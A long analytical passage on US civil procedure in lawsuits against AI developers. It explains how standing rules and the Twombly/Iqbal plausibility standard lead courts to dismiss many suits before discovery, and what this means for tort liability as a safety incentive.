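# Why early AI lawsuits are dismissed, and what that means for liability as a way to make AI safer

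## How a court tests a lawsuit before trial, and why liability is expected to make products safer

In a civil suit against an AI developer, a person or organisation asks a court to make the company pay for a harm or stop doing something. These suits became common in the United States in 2023, after chatbots and image generators had reached the public. Programmers, artists, novelists and ordinary internet users sued companies such as OpenAI, Google and Stability AI, mostly over the text, code and pictures they had collected to train their models. Later suits concerned injuries and deaths. In *Recent Trends in Generative Artificial Intelligence Litigation in the United States* (2023), the law firm K&L Gates found that judges were reluctant to hold developers liable and that a number of complaints had too few specific and technical facts to get past the opening phase.

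Lawyers call the opening phase of a lawsuit the pleading stage. The judge looks only at the complaint, the document that starts the suit, and assumes that the facts in it are true. Nobody has testified yet, and the company has not handed over any evidence. A suit that ends here usually leaves no finding on whether the product was dangerous or its maker careless. This is a drawback in a country that relies on lawsuits for much of its control over AI companies.

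### The course of a civil suit

A federal suit begins when the plaintiff (the party suing) files a complaint, pays a fee and delivers a copy of the complaint to the defendant, according to the U.S. Courts guide *Civil Cases*. In the complaint, the plaintiff describes what happened, says which laws the defendant broke and asks the court for a remedy, such as money (damages) or an order to act or stop acting (an injunction).

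The defendant can then answer the allegations one by one. A company with good lawyers more often files a motion to dismiss first, which is a request to end the suit at the pleading stage. The motion costs little compared with the later stages of a lawsuit, and judges often pause the rest of the case while they decide it.

If the motion fails, the case moves to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. An AI developer could have to produce internal safety tests, messages about a launch date, or records of what a chatbot told a user. After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling that it must win because no important fact is in real dispute. Any remaining claims go to trial, usually before a jury.

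The steps before trial are slow. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued ROSS Intelligence in May 2020 for copying Westlaw material to train a rival research tool. The court let the claims past the motion to dismiss in April 2022, and both sides asked for summary judgment that December, two and a half years after the complaint.

The parties can settle at any point, so very few cases go to trial, according to the National Women's Law Center's *Civil Litigation Process*, a guide for people thinking of suing. A plaintiff who gets past the pleading stage and wins something therefore usually wins a settlement, and the amount reflects what discovery has turned up or might turn up.

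### The two federal tests

Motions to dismiss in federal court mostly rest on two provisions of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and they do quite different jobs.

Under Rule 12(b)(1), a judge dismisses a suit that the court lacks the power to hear. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Under Rule 12(b)(6), a judge dismisses a suit for failure to state a claim when the alleged facts, even if true, would not show a violation of any law the plaintiff can sue under. That can happen because no such law exists, or because the plaintiff has alleged too few facts to show that one was violated.

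Both grounds appear in one short ruling from the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety campaigner, sued in May 2025 to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company showed that it had comprehensive safety measures in place. The judge dismissed the case that September without a hearing. Hunt had no standing because the complaint described harms that AI might one day do to the islands in general. One of the five claims also failed under Rule 12(b)(6). It relied on Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which obliges the state to protect natural resources, and no extra facts could have saved it because OpenAI is not the state.

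Litigants argue more often over whether a complaint alleges enough facts than over whether the law supports the claim. The modern rule on alleging facts comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). Subscribers accused the large regional phone companies of conspiring not to compete, and pointed to the companies' similar behavior. The Court held that this was not enough, because each company had its own reasons to resist new rivals and stay in its home territory. The complaint therefore stopped short of "the line between possibility and plausibility".

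This became the plausibility standard, under which a plaintiff must allege enough facts to make liability plausible and not merely possible. The complaint must contain "enough fact to raise a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence", but it does not have to show that liability is probable. A judge who thinks the plaintiff will almost certainly lose must still let a well-pleaded complaint through. The Court, in adopting this standard, retired a line from a 1957 case that judges had followed, at least on paper, and that allowed dismissal only if it was beyond doubt that the plaintiff could prove no set of facts that would win.

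The Court adopted this standard because of the cost of discovery. It cited an estimate that discovery can account for 90 percent of a suit's cost when the parties use it actively, and it worried that defendants facing such bills would settle even weak claims. Two years later, in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, a suit by a man detained after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Court extended the standard to every federal civil case. Sher, Logue and Arzón (2009) explained to clients that a plaintiff with only conclusions could no longer expect to reach discovery. A plaintiff who alleges that "the company was negligent" is stating a conclusion and would need to add facts, such as "the company's testers reported this fault in March and it launched in April."

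An outsider usually learns what the testers reported in March through discovery, which comes after the court tests the complaint. This hardly matters in the kind of case the Court gave as an example, where a pedestrian pleads that the defendant's car struck them on a named road on a given day. That is enough for the defendant to know what to answer. Someone suing over an AI model can often describe the harm just as precisely, but they can't describe the choice inside the company that led to it or even say, in the training-data suits, whether their own work went into the model. In July 2023 the judge hearing a suit by artists against Stability AI thought it implausible that their pictures lay behind the program's output, given that the developer had trained it on five billion images.

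I don't think *Twombly* and *Iqbal* explain all the early losses, though. In a 2011 review of the case law, U.S. Courts found little sign that *Iqbal* had dramatically changed how judges decide whether a complaint is good enough. The same year, researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research arm, reported that after *Iqbal* judges were granting more motions to dismiss for failure to state a claim, but with leave to amend.

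Leave to amend is permission to rewrite a complaint and refile it, and newspaper reports of a dismissal often omit it. Judges grant it readily. Under the federal rule, which the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 15. Amended and Supplemental Pleadings* repeats, a court "should freely give leave when justice so requires". Hunt got three weeks to amend four of the claims but no leave to amend the public trust claim. In the suit that programmers brought against GitHub over its coding assistant, Copilot, the judge let them rewrite all but two of their claims, and they filed a new complaint in June 2023.

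A dismissal with prejudice permanently ends a claim, unless it is reversed on appeal. A dismissal for lack of standing is normally without prejudice, because a court that has no power to hear a case cannot decide who was right. The plaintiff can then, in principle, bring the same claim in state court.

### Why the choice of court matters

The United States has fifty state court systems as well as the federal one, and most civil suits begin in state court. State law covers nearly all personal injury claims. A dispute under state law can go to federal court if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, according to the legal information site FindLaw.

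The federal standing rule comes from the part of the Constitution that created the federal courts, and it does not bind state courts. Hunt, who had chosen to sue in federal court, argued that Hawaii's supreme court accepts that people with technical expertise and a long record of involvement in an issue have standing to sue over it. The federal judge did not dispute this, but answered that a plaintiff in federal court must meet the stricter federal test.

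State courts also don't have to follow *Twombly*. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in that case, counted 26 states whose courts still used the wording the majority rejected. Some, including Colorado, have since adopted the federal standard, while others, including Washington and Tennessee, have refused. California is a mixed case. Plaintiffs there must plead facts, but when ruling on a demurrer, the state's term for a motion to dismiss, the judge takes those facts as true however unlikely they sound.

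California matters most here because many of the developers are based there. A defendant can often move a state suit to federal court, but if it was sued in its home state, it generally cannot do so on the ground that the parties come from different states. This gives plaintiffs a good reason to sue OpenAI in San Francisco or Los Angeles. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, lists nine suits filed against OpenAI in California's state courts between August and December 2025, seven of them on the same day. The training-data suits of 2023 were mostly filed in federal court, where copyright claims must be brought.

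### Why liability should make products safer

Tort law makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. Part of its purpose is to compensate the injured person, but the argument relevant to AI policy is that it can also prevent injuries, because a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to avoid causing it.

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot, and its testers want another month to see how it responds to users who talk about suicide. The delay would cost the company sales. If the families of users who die can never recover damages, the company only loses money by waiting, even if waiting might save lives. If they can recover damages, delaying the release may be cheaper than paying them. This incentive works even if the company cares only about profit, and even if no one sues, as long as the company believes that someone would sue over a death and could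 win.

Economists call this making a firm internalise its externalities, the costs it would otherwise leave to other people. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) recounts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that scholars and judges in the mid-twentieth century reshaped American tort law around mass-produced goods so that manufacturers would bear the cost of the injuries their products caused. They relied heavily on strict product liability, under which the maker of a defective product pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Under the older rule, negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

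A negligence case is harder to bring than a strict liability case. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of California argued that an injured customer can hardly be expected to know the manufacturing process well enough to say what went wrong. Under strict liability, the customer doesn't have to. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI, because no state court has settled whether software counts as a product. So a plaintiff may well have to show that an AI company was careless without having seen its records.

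Ball would shield developers from tort suits over their customers' misuse if the developers accept oversight by government-licensed private bodies. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law and also wants government or neutral experts to check developers' safety work before harm occurs. Ball calls tort liability America's "current default governance mechanism" for advanced AI. Ramakrishnan agrees, explaining that tort law covers risky conduct automatically, before any legislature acts, while regulation of the companies building the most capable models is still "anemic and haphazard".

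A default of this kind works only if some suits survive a motion to dismiss. If a developer can expect a judge to end nearly every case on the complaint alone, it expects to pay only for that motion when its product causes harm. Its documents stay private, and injured people have nothing to bargain with. The extra month of testing then costs the developer money without saving it any.

Some dismissals do not weaken deterrence. The pleading stage exists to throw out bad claims, and a company that pays for harms it did not cause, or could not have prevented, learns nothing useful about safety. Deterrence suffers when this stage also removes suits over real and preventable injuries, or when its cost discourages people from suing. Ramakrishnan thinks that plaintiffs hurt by flagrant misbehaviour, such as a chatbot that urges a child towards suicide, will usually find enough evidence to reach a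 jury, but that the burden of finding it lowers what they can settle for and may stop some from suing at all. The best early evidence that such plaintiffs can get past the pleading stage is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother whose teenage son died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida refused in 2025 to throw out most of that case, and by January 2026 the company and Google had agreed to settle it along with four others. Hunt's suit and the artists' suit went very differently, so the open question is which kinds of suit fail at the pleading stage, and whether those suits would have made developers more careful.

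## Standing: suits dismissed because no one could show a concrete injury

Most of the people who lost AI suits over standing had a genuine grievance. A hospital patient did not want Google to have copies of his medical records. News publishers did not want OpenAI to strip their writers' names from articles before training ChatGPT on them. But they could not show a federal judge that they had suffered a concrete injury as a result. Judges decide standing first, so when a plaintiff lacks it, the court never rules on whether the company broke the law.

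To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Most of these plaintiffs fail to show the injury, which must be concrete (real, not abstract), personal to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. A man who spends a week in hospital because a chatbot told him to take ten times the proper dose of a drug has standing, but a neighbor who hears the story and fears that the chatbot will one day poison somebody does not meet the injury requirement.

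A plaintiff has to show standing separately for each remedy. The man can seek damages for his week in hospital, but if he has given up chatbots for good, he probably can't get a federal judge to order changes to the product, because the changes wouldn't help him.

### What the Supreme Court counts as an injury

Two Supreme Court decisions are the main obstacles to standing for AI plaintiffs. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the US government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. The plaintiffs regularly talked with people the government might well want to watch, but they lost 5–4. For the law to harm them, the government would have had to target those contacts, use this law rather than its other surveillance powers, get a special court's approval, succeed in the interception, and catch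 a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. The Court called this a "highly attenuated chain of possibilities" and held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending".

Some plaintiffs had already spent money because of their fear, for instance on flights to meet sources in person. The Court held that this spending did not give them standing either, since otherwise anyone could gain standing by spending money to guard against a remote danger. In a footnote, it acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and a year later it listed "certainly impending" injury and "substantial risk" as alternatives.

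In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the defendant was a large credit bureau that sold a service for checking names against a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The service compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. One of them, Sergio Ramirez, found out when a car dealer refused to sell him a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people under a federal statute that requires credit bureaus to take reasonable care over accuracy. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that only 1,853 of them could recover damages for the inaccuracy, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but no business had seen it. The Court compared them to the subject of a defamatory letter that its writer never sends.

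Congress can create a new legal right, but breaching it is not an injury by itself. The plaintiff has to show a harm closely related to one American courts have traditionally recognised, such as damage to reputation or property. The 6,332 people whose reports had not been sent out also argued that TransUnion might have sent them at any moment. The Court answered that people can't collect damages for the risk of a harm that never happened, although a person facing an imminent and substantial risk can ask for an injunction to prevent the harm.

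This leaves people worried about AI with few grounds to sue. Someone exposed to a dangerous product for a year but not harmed can't recover damages for the exposure, and can get a court order only if harm is imminent.

### Patient records, a robot lawyer and an email assistant

Matt Dinerstein was an inpatient at the University of Chicago's hospital in 2015. In 2017 the university and Google began a project to predict patients' medical needs with machine learning, and the university gave Google several years of records. The university had removed names and other identifying details but left in treatment dates and doctors' notes. The contract forbade Google to identify patients. Dinerstein sued in 2019, arguing that Google was unusually able to identify them by matching the dates against location data from their phones.

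A trial judge dismissed *Dinerstein v. Google* in 2020 for failure to state a claim. In July 2023 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled instead that Dinerstein lacked standing. He did not allege that Google had identified him or tried to. He also complained that the hospital had broken its promise of confidentiality, but the court, following *TransUnion*, held that a broken promise is not an injury unless it causes harm. He could in principle still sue in Illinois state court, though the trial judge had already rejected his legal claims.

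The dismissal is easy to defend on those facts but harder to defend as a general rule, because patients have almost no way of finding out that a company has re-identified their records. The evidence would be in the company's own logs, which plaintiffs can't see until discovery.

Email users had the same difficulty showing a concrete injury in *Thele v. Google*, which a federal court in Northern California decided in July 2026. Google had asked people to opt in to its Gemini assistant in Gmail, Chat and Meet, but later turned it on by default and let them opt out. The plaintiffs alleged that Gemini tracked their private communications and "could have" picked up financial and medical details. The law blog Inside Class Actions concluded that plaintiffs must plausibly allege what an AI tool actually did, not just what it could do. That is hard for users because they can't see what software has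 read.

DoNotPay sold legal documents and advice online and advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". MillerKing, a small Chicago law firm, sued it for false advertising on behalf of law firms generally, because DoNotPay had no license to practice law. In November 2023 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed the suit, *MillerKing v. DoNotPay*, for lack of standing, because the firm had not alleged that DoNotPay had taken clients or fees from it or harmed its reputation.

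The injured parties were DoNotPay's customers, one of whom had already sued it in a San Francisco state court that March, complaining that its documents were unusable. The Federal Trade Commission, which does not have to show an injury of its own, also pursued DoNotPay over its advertising, and the company agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000. The public therefore lost very little when MillerKing's suit was dismissed, because better placed plaintiffs brought claims.

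### Two publishers, one complaint, opposite answers

The case that commentators once cited as the clearest example of an AI suit dismissed for lack of standing has since been revived. In February 2024 two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI in federal court in New York under section 1202(b) of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids intentionally removing "copyright management information" (an article's title, its author's name, the copyright notice) with reason to know that doing so will help or hide an infringement. They alleged that OpenAI had collected thousands of their articles, removed this information and trained ChatGPT on the rest.

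The plaintiffs had tactical reasons for choosing this statute over an ordinary copyright claim. A developer accused of copying can plead fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed copying, but fair use is no defence to a section 1202(b) claim. The statute also sets damages of at least $2,500 per violation, so 4,000 articles would come to at least $10 million without any proof of loss. The *TransUnion* requirement is hardest to meet in this kind of claim, where the statute sets the damages and the plaintiff has lost nothing measurable.

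Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the suit that November, rejecting both of the publishers' theories of standing (McMahon, 2024, *Decision and Order*). For damages, the publishers argued that removing the information interfered with their property, much as copyright infringement does. McMahon answered that section 1202 does not forbid copying, since a company that copied the articles but left the bylines in place would not violate it. Congress had passed it, she wrote, to prevent fraud and misinformation in online markets. The publishers had not alleged that ChatGPT had shown anyone an article with the information removed, so their claim was like one over a defamatory letter kept in a drawer and never sent.

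To support their request for an injunction, the publishers argued that ChatGPT might reproduce their articles without credit in the future. OpenAI conceded that this would be a traditional kind of harm, close to defamation or passing off someone's work as one's own, and disputed only how likely it was. McMahon thought it "remote", given how much text the model had learned from. The publishers' figures on plagiarism were for an earlier version of ChatGPT.

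McMahon then said the real grievance was that OpenAI had used the articles without paying for them, and that whether some other law covers this "remains to be seen".

RightsTech's *AI, Copyright and Stochastic Harm*, a commentary on the dismissal, attributes the problem to a mismatch between the law and how generative models work. Courts want an identifiable cause and effect, while a model only makes it more or less likely that a given article will appear in a given answer. This argument has some merit and also applies to safety, since a model that gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations harms someone, but no one can say in advance whom. It overstates the problem, though, because courts routinely deal with probabilistic harms once one has happened. They balk when the plaintiff is only a member of a group that might be harmed.

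The same law firm, Loevy & Loevy, had filed a very similar suit for another news site, The Intercept, on the same day. It went to Jed Rakoff, a different judge in the same courthouse, who let the claim over the stripped information go ahead against OpenAI. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Rakoff saw in the removal "the same kind of property-based harms traditionally actionable in copyright". The right was fairly new, but it protected an author's property in original work, which American courts have long protected.

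The defendant, the statute and the alleged conduct were the same in both cases, but the judges disagreed over what section 1202 is for. If it exists to stop fraud, a missing byline harms nobody until a reader sees the article without it, but if it protects an author's property, removing the byline is itself the harm.

Other judges agreed with Rakoff. In April 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) found that The New York Times, the Daily News and other publishers had standing for similar claims against OpenAI. The court relied on Rakoff's decision, according to Sterne Kessler's *Newsrooms vs. Neural Nets* (2025). The New York Times still lost its section 1202(b)(1) claim against OpenAI for failure to state a claim.

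Raw Story had meanwhile tried to amend its complaint with details of how OpenAI had loaded the articles into its training sets, but McMahon refused the amendment on April 3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Raw Story Denied Opportunity to Amend OpenAI Copyright Suit* (2025). Two weeks later, the publishers asked the court to reconsider both the dismissal and the refusal (Loevy & Loevy, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Raw Story Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration*, 2025). The motion failed, and they appealed in July.

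On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, vacated the dismissal and told the trial court to let the publishers amend, according to Raw Story's (2026) report on its own case. *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) gives the vote as two to one. Judge Richard Wesley wrote for the majority that OpenAI's alleged method of stripping the information involved making unauthorised copies of the articles, which is a very traditional kind of copyright injury. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented because the publishers would have suffered that harm even if OpenAI had kept every byline, which is close to McMahon's point about the real grievance.

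The majority did not choose between McMahon and Rakoff. It left "for another day" whether removing a byline is an injury by itself, and found a different injury in the same facts. In practice the ruling helps publishers a lot, since a company can hardly remove the byline from text it has not copied. It does not help people in Dinerstein's position, who can show a broken promise but no harm of a kind courts have long recognized.

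The delay matters too. Raw Story sued in February 2024, and two years and nine months later it had won permission to rewrite its complaint, but OpenAI had not had to defend what it did with the articles.

### A whole state at risk

Raw Story's suit has little to do with safety, but Tamlyn Hunt's was entirely about it. Hunt asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company had proper safeguards. The complaint covered OpenAI's own warnings about advanced AI, its decision in April 2025 to drop certain guardrails against misinformation, and many dangers to the islands, including lost professional jobs, automation in tourism, misuse of Hawaiian language and culture, threats to defence infrastructure, and interference with elections.

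The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii italicized the verbs in Hunt's list of harms: jobs "could" face disruption, AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and the language "could" face new challenges. None of these harms was certainly impending, and none was personal to Hunt, since any other resident of Hawaii could have written the same complaint.

Hunt answered the second point by citing expertise in AI safety and years of advocacy. The judge rejected this argument in 2025, citing a strikingly similar 1988 appeals ruling, *Johnson v. Weinberger*. Clifford Johnson, a computer specialist, had sued the US defense secretary over the danger of launching nuclear missiles on a computer's warning of attack. The court held that his professional knowledge of computers gave him no special right to sue.

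Hunt also failed to show that a court order would remedy the alleged injury. OpenAI pointed out that other companies sold similar systems, so an order against OpenAI alone would still leave Hawaii at risk. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 2007 case in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's inaction on greenhouse gases even though new rules would solve only part of the problem. The judge found that case different because Congress had specifically authorised that kind of challenge, while no statute authorised Hunt's.

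This part of the reasoning should worry anyone who hopes that courts will restrain AI developers before harm occurs. Several companies offer comparable models, so each can argue that stopping it alone would not remove the danger. A company can't make that argument once its product has hurt a particular person, because damages from that company are a complete remedy.

The judge let Hunt try again because a personal and imminent injury was still conceivable. OpenAI had also argued that AI regulation is a "political question" for Congress and the president. Hunt objected in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that neither had done anything to regulate AI. The judge did not rule on OpenAI's argument.

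A federal judge in California had already dismissed a similar complaint in 2024, in *Cousart v. OpenAI*. That complaint was sprawling and included warnings about AI's risks to humanity, and the judge told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The judge was brusque but had a point about remedies. Hunt's injunction would have made one federal judge decide, on behalf of more than a million residents, which safety measures were good enough for ChatGPT. Many of those residents were presumably happy to keep using it.

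### A lie that nobody believed, and one that customers did

A plaintiff without an injury can also lose in state court, and at a later stage of the case. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary contained an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl was suspicious, checked with the foundation and published nothing.

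Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court. The judge let the case past the pleading stage, but granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025, after discovery. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, attributes the win to two failures of proof. The firm says Walters could not show that a reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about made-up answers and the red flags in that conversation. It says Walters also could not show any fault, even carelessness, because OpenAI had worked hard to reduce such errors. This account favors the firm's client. The judge also ruled against Walters because he had no damages to recover, as he had admitted under oath.

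A federal judge might well have dismissed Walters at the start because the plaintiff had shown no concrete harm. Georgia's courts took two years to reach the same result, and OpenAI had to go through discovery in the meantime. OpenAI also benefited from having taken care, since its efforts to reduce errors were part of its defence. Its warnings helped too, and they are much cheaper than fixing the model.

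*LTL LED v. Google* involves the kind of concrete injury that Walters lacked. LTL LED, a Minnesota solar installer that trades as Wolf River Electric, sued Google in 2025. It alleges that the AI-written summary at the top of Google's search results falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The company says customers cancelled contracts because of this, and it wants more than $100 million. Google moved the case from state to federal court, so the first dispute was over which court should hear it. LTL LED should have standing because it can put a figure on its cancelled contracts, but it may still lose, since it has to prove that the summary caused the cancellations and that Google was at fault.

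### Suing over a danger before it does any harm

A federal court will seldom hear a suit over an AI risk that has not yet hurt anyone. In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court left an exception for risks that are imminent and substantial, and cases about stolen data give some idea of what qualifies. In 2015 the Seventh Circuit let customers of the department store Neiman Marcus sue after hackers had exposed some 350,000 payment cards, about 9,200 of which thieves had already misused. The remaining customers had lost nothing, but someone had deliberately stolen their card numbers and was using other people's. Dinerstein, whom the same court later turned away, could not point to any theft or misuse of his data.

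A plaintiff suing an AI company would need something similar. Raw Story might have had a better chance of an injunction if it had shown the current ChatGPT reproducing its articles. If a woman's former partner were using a chatbot to plan attacks on her, and she could show that the company knew and had left his account open, she would have a strong argument that the danger was imminent, personal and within the company's power to reduce. A general forecast of harm would not be enough, even a well-founded one from the company's own executives.

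The standing rule reduces safety less than it first appears, because the prospect of a lawsuit after an injury can deter a developer beforehand. If a flaw has a one in a thousand chance of causing a $10 million injury, a developer that expects to pay for the injury has reason to spend up to $10,000 fixing the flaw today, even though no one can sue over it yet. For ordinary accidents with identifiable victims, the standing rule leaves that incentive intact.

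The standing rule also fails for harms that a later lawsuit can't fully remedy. Some victims never learn they were harmed, as when someone quietly re-identifies their medical records. Other harms are spread so thinly that no one person can show a share. Still others would be too large for the company to pay for. A developer worth $500 billion would lose no more from a $5 trillion disaster than from a $500 billion one, so for the worst outcomes, damages paid afterwards are a poor substitute for prevention. Hunt's suit was about this last kind of harm, for which the standing rule is least helpful.

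Abolishing the federal rule would not open the courts to such suits, though, because tort law has its own injury requirement. Negligence requires actual damage in every state, and a judge in Honolulu or San Francisco who found that Hunt had standing would still have asked what harm OpenAI's carelessness had done to Hunt. A few kinds of state claim are less strict. Massachusetts, for example, has let smokers with early signs of lung damage sue a tobacco company for the cost of cancer screening before they fell ill. Nobody has yet shown what the equivalent would be for someone exposed to a chatbot.

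Filing in state court avoids the federal test for standing. If the company moves the case to federal court and the judge there finds no standing, the judge has to send it back rather than dismiss it, so defendants have much less reason to argue that the plaintiff lacks standing. After *TransUnion*, if a federal statute let any citizen sue a developer for skipping a safety test, most citizens would still lack standing in federal court. A state could pass the same law and let its own judges hear the cases.

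## Failure to state a claim: missing facts and legal theories that do not fit

A plaintiff who shows a concrete injury to establish standing must also describe a violation of law. According to the National Law Review's *Lawsuits Against Web Scraping to Train AI* (2024), most lawsuits over AI tools had been unsuccessful by May 2024, and many claims had failed because the plaintiffs pleaded too few facts or relied on unworkable legal theories.

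How much such a dismissal weakens deterrence depends largely on whether the plaintiff can fix the problem. Lawyers can shorten a rambling complaint and sometimes find a better law to sue under, but they can't supply a fact that exists only in the developer's files.

### Nearly 200 pages about the dangers of AI

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of a large group. In 2023 several law firms filed class actions for internet users whose posts and personal details AI developers had copied from the web. One was *Cousart v. OpenAI*, in which the judge reminded the plaintiffs that they were not at a town hall meeting. Another, *Leovy v. Google*, had some of the same plaintiffs, lawyers and claims.

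The Cousart complaint, already amended once, ran to nearly 200 pages. It compared the risks of AI with those of nuclear weapons and, according to a news report on ciplawyer.cn (2024), spent more than three pages on copyright although the plaintiffs had brought no copyright claim. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that the clutter made it nearly impossible to assess the legal claims. He let the plaintiffs try again because he could not tell whether they had a case "once all the mud is scraped off the walls of the complaint" (quoted in Barcott, 2024, *AI Lawsuits Worth Watching*).

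Chhabria warned that he would dismiss the next version with prejudice if it had the same faults. He also doubted that the plaintiffs or their lawyers could be trusted to represent the millions of people they wanted to sue for, even if the case got past the pleading stage. It is unclear whether they refiled.

A few days later Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the Google suit too. The judge relied on Chhabria's order and the overlap between the cases, and gave the plaintiffs 21 days to file a new complaint (*Judge grants Google's motion to dismiss complaint of Jill Leovy*, on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World).

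Barcott reads the two rulings as a message that Northern California's judges will decide AI cases on established law and ignore general fears about the technology. That fairly describes the tone, but neither judge decided whether copying people's posts without asking was legal. Neither had certified a class (formally approved the group suit), so the rulings bound only the named plaintiffs, and other internet users kept whatever claims they had. The dismissals therefore did little harm to safety, and the plaintiffs' lawyers are mostly to blame for them. The plausibility standard probably contributed a little, because lawyers who know that a judge may find too few facts in a complaint have a reason to put in everything they can think of.

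### Facts that only the company has

Better drafting doesn't help when only the company has the important facts. A man who falls ill after following a chatbot's medical advice has to plead facts that make it plausible that the company was careless. The most convincing fact would be a warning from the company's own testers, but he can't demand their reports until discovery, and he will usually get discovery only if the judge finds his complaint plausible without them.

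Wealthy plaintiffs can get caught in this circle too, as Elon Musk's AI company xAI did. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and now belongs to SpaceX. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring away employees and obtaining trade secrets, including source code, through them. An employee who takes confidential files has broken the law, but that alone does not make the new employer liable. The old employer must also connect the new one to the theft, for instance by showing that the new employer encouraged the employee or knowingly used the files. Evidence of that would mostly be in OpenAI's messages and code.

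Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI in February 2026, with leave to amend, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI induced anyone to steal trade secrets or misused them, according to the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, adds that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the stolen material.

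xAI had three weeks to rewrite the complaint and asked for six months, so that it could investigate. OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused the pause in March, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) gives the reason: xAI should have looked into the facts properly before it sued.

The new complaint focused on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI. It cited questions OpenAI asked about Li's past work while recruiting Li, and a presentation Li had prepared, according to heise online's *AI secrets*. Lin dismissed this version on June 15, 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*). Companies routinely ask recruits what they have worked on, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*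 (2026) reports that Lin did not accept such a question as encouragement to steal. xAI also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. Lin thought another attempt would be "futile", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

If xAI's complaint had survived dismissal, xAI would still have had to prove that one stolen file affected a large AI model, which Beck Reed Riden considers a second and perhaps harder problem, particularly before discovery. Nobody can open a trained model and point to where a particular document went in, the way an engineer could take out a copied engine part and measure it.

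### Why judges keep the rule anyway

But xAI may have lost because OpenAI did nothing wrong, and the plausibility standard is meant to stop such suits before discovery makes them expensive. The majority in *Twombly* doubted that judges could weed out bad claims later by closely supervising discovery.

The argument is particularly strong when the plaintiff is a competitor. Discovery would have let xAI's lawyers question OpenAI about its hiring and its code, which a rival might value whether or not it won. In its answer to the suit, OpenAI (2025) described it as the latest in a series of meritless cases by Musk, who had sued in California, withdrawn, sued again and then filed another suit in Texas. That is one side's account of a bitter feud. Even so, a rule that opened a company's files to any suspicious competitor would attract suits that have little to do with harm.

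xAI also had other ways to learn what happened. A lawsuit against Li and an FBI investigation were both continuing, heise online reported in June, and either might uncover what xAI couldn't plead.

The rule's weakness is that a judge reading a complaint can't distinguish a plaintiff who has no case from one whose evidence is in the defendant's files, because both complaints lack the same facts. If a developer skipped a safety test, or ran one and ignored the results, there may be no trace of that outside the company.

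Appeals courts have softened the standard for cases where the defendant alone holds the evidence. In *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), a record companies' suit over music sharing, the federal appeals court in New York said that plaintiffs in this position may plead a fact they only believe to be true. The federal appeals court that covers California has since followed that ruling. In practice, judges still want some separate fact suggesting that the belief is true, and a routine question to a job candidate would not have been enough.

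Plaintiffs can get facts from a former employee, researchers who test the product, or the company's own publications. A family suing over a chatbot's conversations with a relative may have the transcript, which is one reason the death and injury suits have gone better. Legislators can also require companies to disclose safety information before anyone sues.

### A defendant outside the law's categories

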